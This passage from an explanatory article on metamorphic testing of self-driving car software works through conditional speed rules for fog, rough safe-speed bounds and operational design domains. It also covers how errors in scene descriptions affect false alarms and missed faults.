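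Their condition also discards pairs in which the added weather takes the car out of its domain. These pairs are worth testing, and ISO calls for tests inside, across and outside the domain's boundary. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, and the tester adds a downpour, the system should hand over to a person, switch to a reduced mode or bring the car to a safe state. A relation that expects the car to keep the same speed or drive 20 percent slower doesn't describe that response.

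Some testers look for the point at which a condition fails. In *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming*, Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024) test control software, such as the part of a drone that holds its altitude. Engineers often design this software assuming that the response is proportional to the command. If it is, doubling the requested changes in height should double the changes in the drone's flight. If it doesn't, the drone has left the range in which the engineers' guarantees hold, and testers need to check its behaviour directly. Someone testing a self-driving car could similarly increase the rain in small steps to find where the car stops keeping to its stated limits.

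### A conditional rule for the fog example

For fog, the tester can replace the manufacturer's limit with the safe speed from the stopping formula. Let v₁ be the speed a model chooses in clear air, v₂ the speed it chooses in fog, and v_safe the safe speed for the foggy road. The rule has two branches:

- If v₁ is higher than v_safe, v₂ must not exceed v_safe.
- Otherwise, v₂ must not exceed v₁ by more than a small tolerance.

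With 50 m of view on a dry road, v_safe is about 65 km/h. The table compares this rule, with a tolerance of 3 km/h, with the two simpler kinds of relation:

| Clear air | Fog | Conditional rule | Same speed, within 10 km/h | At least 20% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 65 km/h | pass | alarm | pass |
| 90 km/h | 72 km/h | alarm | alarm | pass |
| 90 km/h | 90 km/h | alarm | pass | alarm |
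| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | pass | pass | alarm |
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | alarm | alarm | alarm |

Only the conditional rule gives the right result in every row. In the last row, the car could still stop in time, but fog is no reason to speed up. It may have been travelling at 30 km/h because of a bend or a speed limit, which the stopping formula does not include. On a wet road, v_safe falls to 54 km/h, so the car that slows from 90 to 65 fails too. The results for the other car stay the same.

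The rule has a small flaw where the branches meet. A car doing 64 km/h in clear air comes under the second branch, which allows it to do 67 km/h in fog. The tester can fix this by always applying the lower of the two limits:

v₂ ≤ min(v_safe, v₁ + 3)

This version also fits the form that Zhu and colleagues use. Their applicability condition can mention only inputs, so it can't include v₁, which is an output of the model. Here the applicability condition is that fog leaves 50 m of visibility on a dry road, and the inequality is the correctness condition. In a simulator, the tester also has to give the car time to brake, since slowing gently from 90 to 65 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 2.3 seconds.

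The first limit, v₂ ≤ v_safe, doesn't contain v₁, so it is an ordinary specification. Checking it requires no source case, but it does require knowing the sight distance and the grip. Only the second limit compares two outputs, and by itself it is just the weak directional relation that forbids speeding up.

### The return of the oracle problem

A tester who has to work out the safe speed before applying a relation seems to have lost the main advantage of metamorphic testing.

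For speed, this objection is largely correct. But an upper limit is much easier to find than the right speed, and a rough one is often enough. Suppose the tester knows only that the fog leaves between 40 and 60 m of view and that the car can brake at between 4 and 7 m/s². The safe speed then lies somewhere between 46 and 73 km/h:

| Speed in fog | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 46 km/h | Can stop in time |
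| 46 to 73 km/h | Undecided |
| Above 73 km/h | Can't stop in time |

The car that holds 90 km/h fails and the car that holds 30 km/h passes, whatever the exact figures are. A car that slows from 90 to 65 km/h falls in the undecided band, so the tester can leave it out or ask a person to look at it. The test will miss some cars that are slightly too fast, but it won't fail a car for slowing down correctly.

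Human drivers also manage with rough bounds. DEKRA's *In poor visibility, the rule of thumb is that distance should equal speed* (2025) gives one in its title. If distance means visibility in metres and speed is in km/h, the rule would allow 50 km/h when visibility is 50 m. That speed is a little below the calculated limits for both dry and wet roads.

The tester needs an accurate figure for the car's reaction time. The calculations above use 1.5 seconds, which suits a human driver. A car whose software brakes 0.2 seconds after a lorry comes into view could stop from 90 km/h in just under 50 m on a dry road. A test that assumed human reactions would wrongly fail it. On a wet road, the same car would need about 83 m, so it would still have to slow down.

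### Conditions without end

Safe driving depends on more than fog and grip. A tester could add conditions for bends, hidden pedestrians, worn tyres, roadworks and the car behind, but ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 combinations. ISO accepts that no practical definition of a domain will cover everything a car may meet, and ASAM makes the same point about lists of attributes in its concept paper.

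The effect of forgetting a condition depends on whether the rule sets a maximum speed or requires the same speed. Most hazards a tester might forget, such as ice or a parked van, lower the safe speed, so a car that exceeds the limit calculated without them is also too fast with them. Leaving them out of a maximum-speed rule can therefore hide a fault, but it can't cause a false alarm. For example, if a van hides the pavement, the safe speed might be 27 km/h, and a test that considered only the fog would wrongly pass a car doing 50. A rule that requires the same speed can cause false alarms, because any forgotten hazard can make the car correctly slow down and fail the test.

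The tester needs to include the facts that raise the safe speed, such as faster reactions or a lidar that detects obstacles further away than the camera does. These are properties of the car, so its developer should know them.

The tester also needs a default for conditions that nobody listed. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) distinguish restrictive definitions, which include only what they list, from permissive ones, which include everything they don't exclude, and they choose a restrictive one. Suppose nobody listed wildfire smoke as a condition for a relation. With a restrictive definition, a picture with smoke goes untested, which could leave a fault undiscovered. With a permissive definition, the relation applies to the picture and may raise a false alarm.

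Someone still has to write the conditions, and they can get them wrong. ASAM's concept paper writes its fog rule in two trial notations. Read literally, one version permits speeds up to 40 km/h *except* in heavy fog. Another line forbids higher speeds in heavy fog, so the car couldn't drive in it at all.

*Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) takes conditions from test results instead. If a relation holds for some inputs and fails for others, the difference between those inputs may provide a condition. The researchers did this by hand and found it can be tedious and slow. A more serious drawback for driving is that the method could turn a model's faults into exceptions. If a model never slows down in fog, testers using this method could conclude that the rule about slowing down doesn't apply in fog.

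### When the scene description is wrong

A condition helps only if the tester can tell whether it is true. *AutoMT* uses ChatGPT-4o to describe the scene and again to check that the type of road hasn't changed. About 98 percent of Californian clips and 99 percent of German ones passed that check, but a clip would also pass if the model made the same mistake both times.

The earlier invented example, in which the car had to slow down in 300 of 1,000 pairs of images, shows how much such errors matter. Suppose the tester's description of the scene is wrong in 5 percent of those 300 pairs and in 5 percent of the other 700:

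| Rule | False alarms for a car that drives correctly | Faults found in a car that never slows | Faults missed in a car that never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always slower | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Conditional, perfect descriptions | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Conditional, 5% of descriptions wrong | 35 | 285 | 15 |

Even with errors, the conditional rule is far better than requiring the same speed. It does worse when dangerous scenes are rare. If the error rate stayed the same but only 20 of the 1,000 pairs required slowing down, the rule would raise 49 false alarms for the correct car and find 19 faults in the other.

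In a simulator that models both grip and visibility, the tester can set them directly and needs no description. Zhu and colleagues use the same remedy for sine, where the tester constructs the second input to make the condition true. With recorded photographs, the tester can choose how far the camera sees through the added fog, but has to estimate the grip or look for it in the car's other records.
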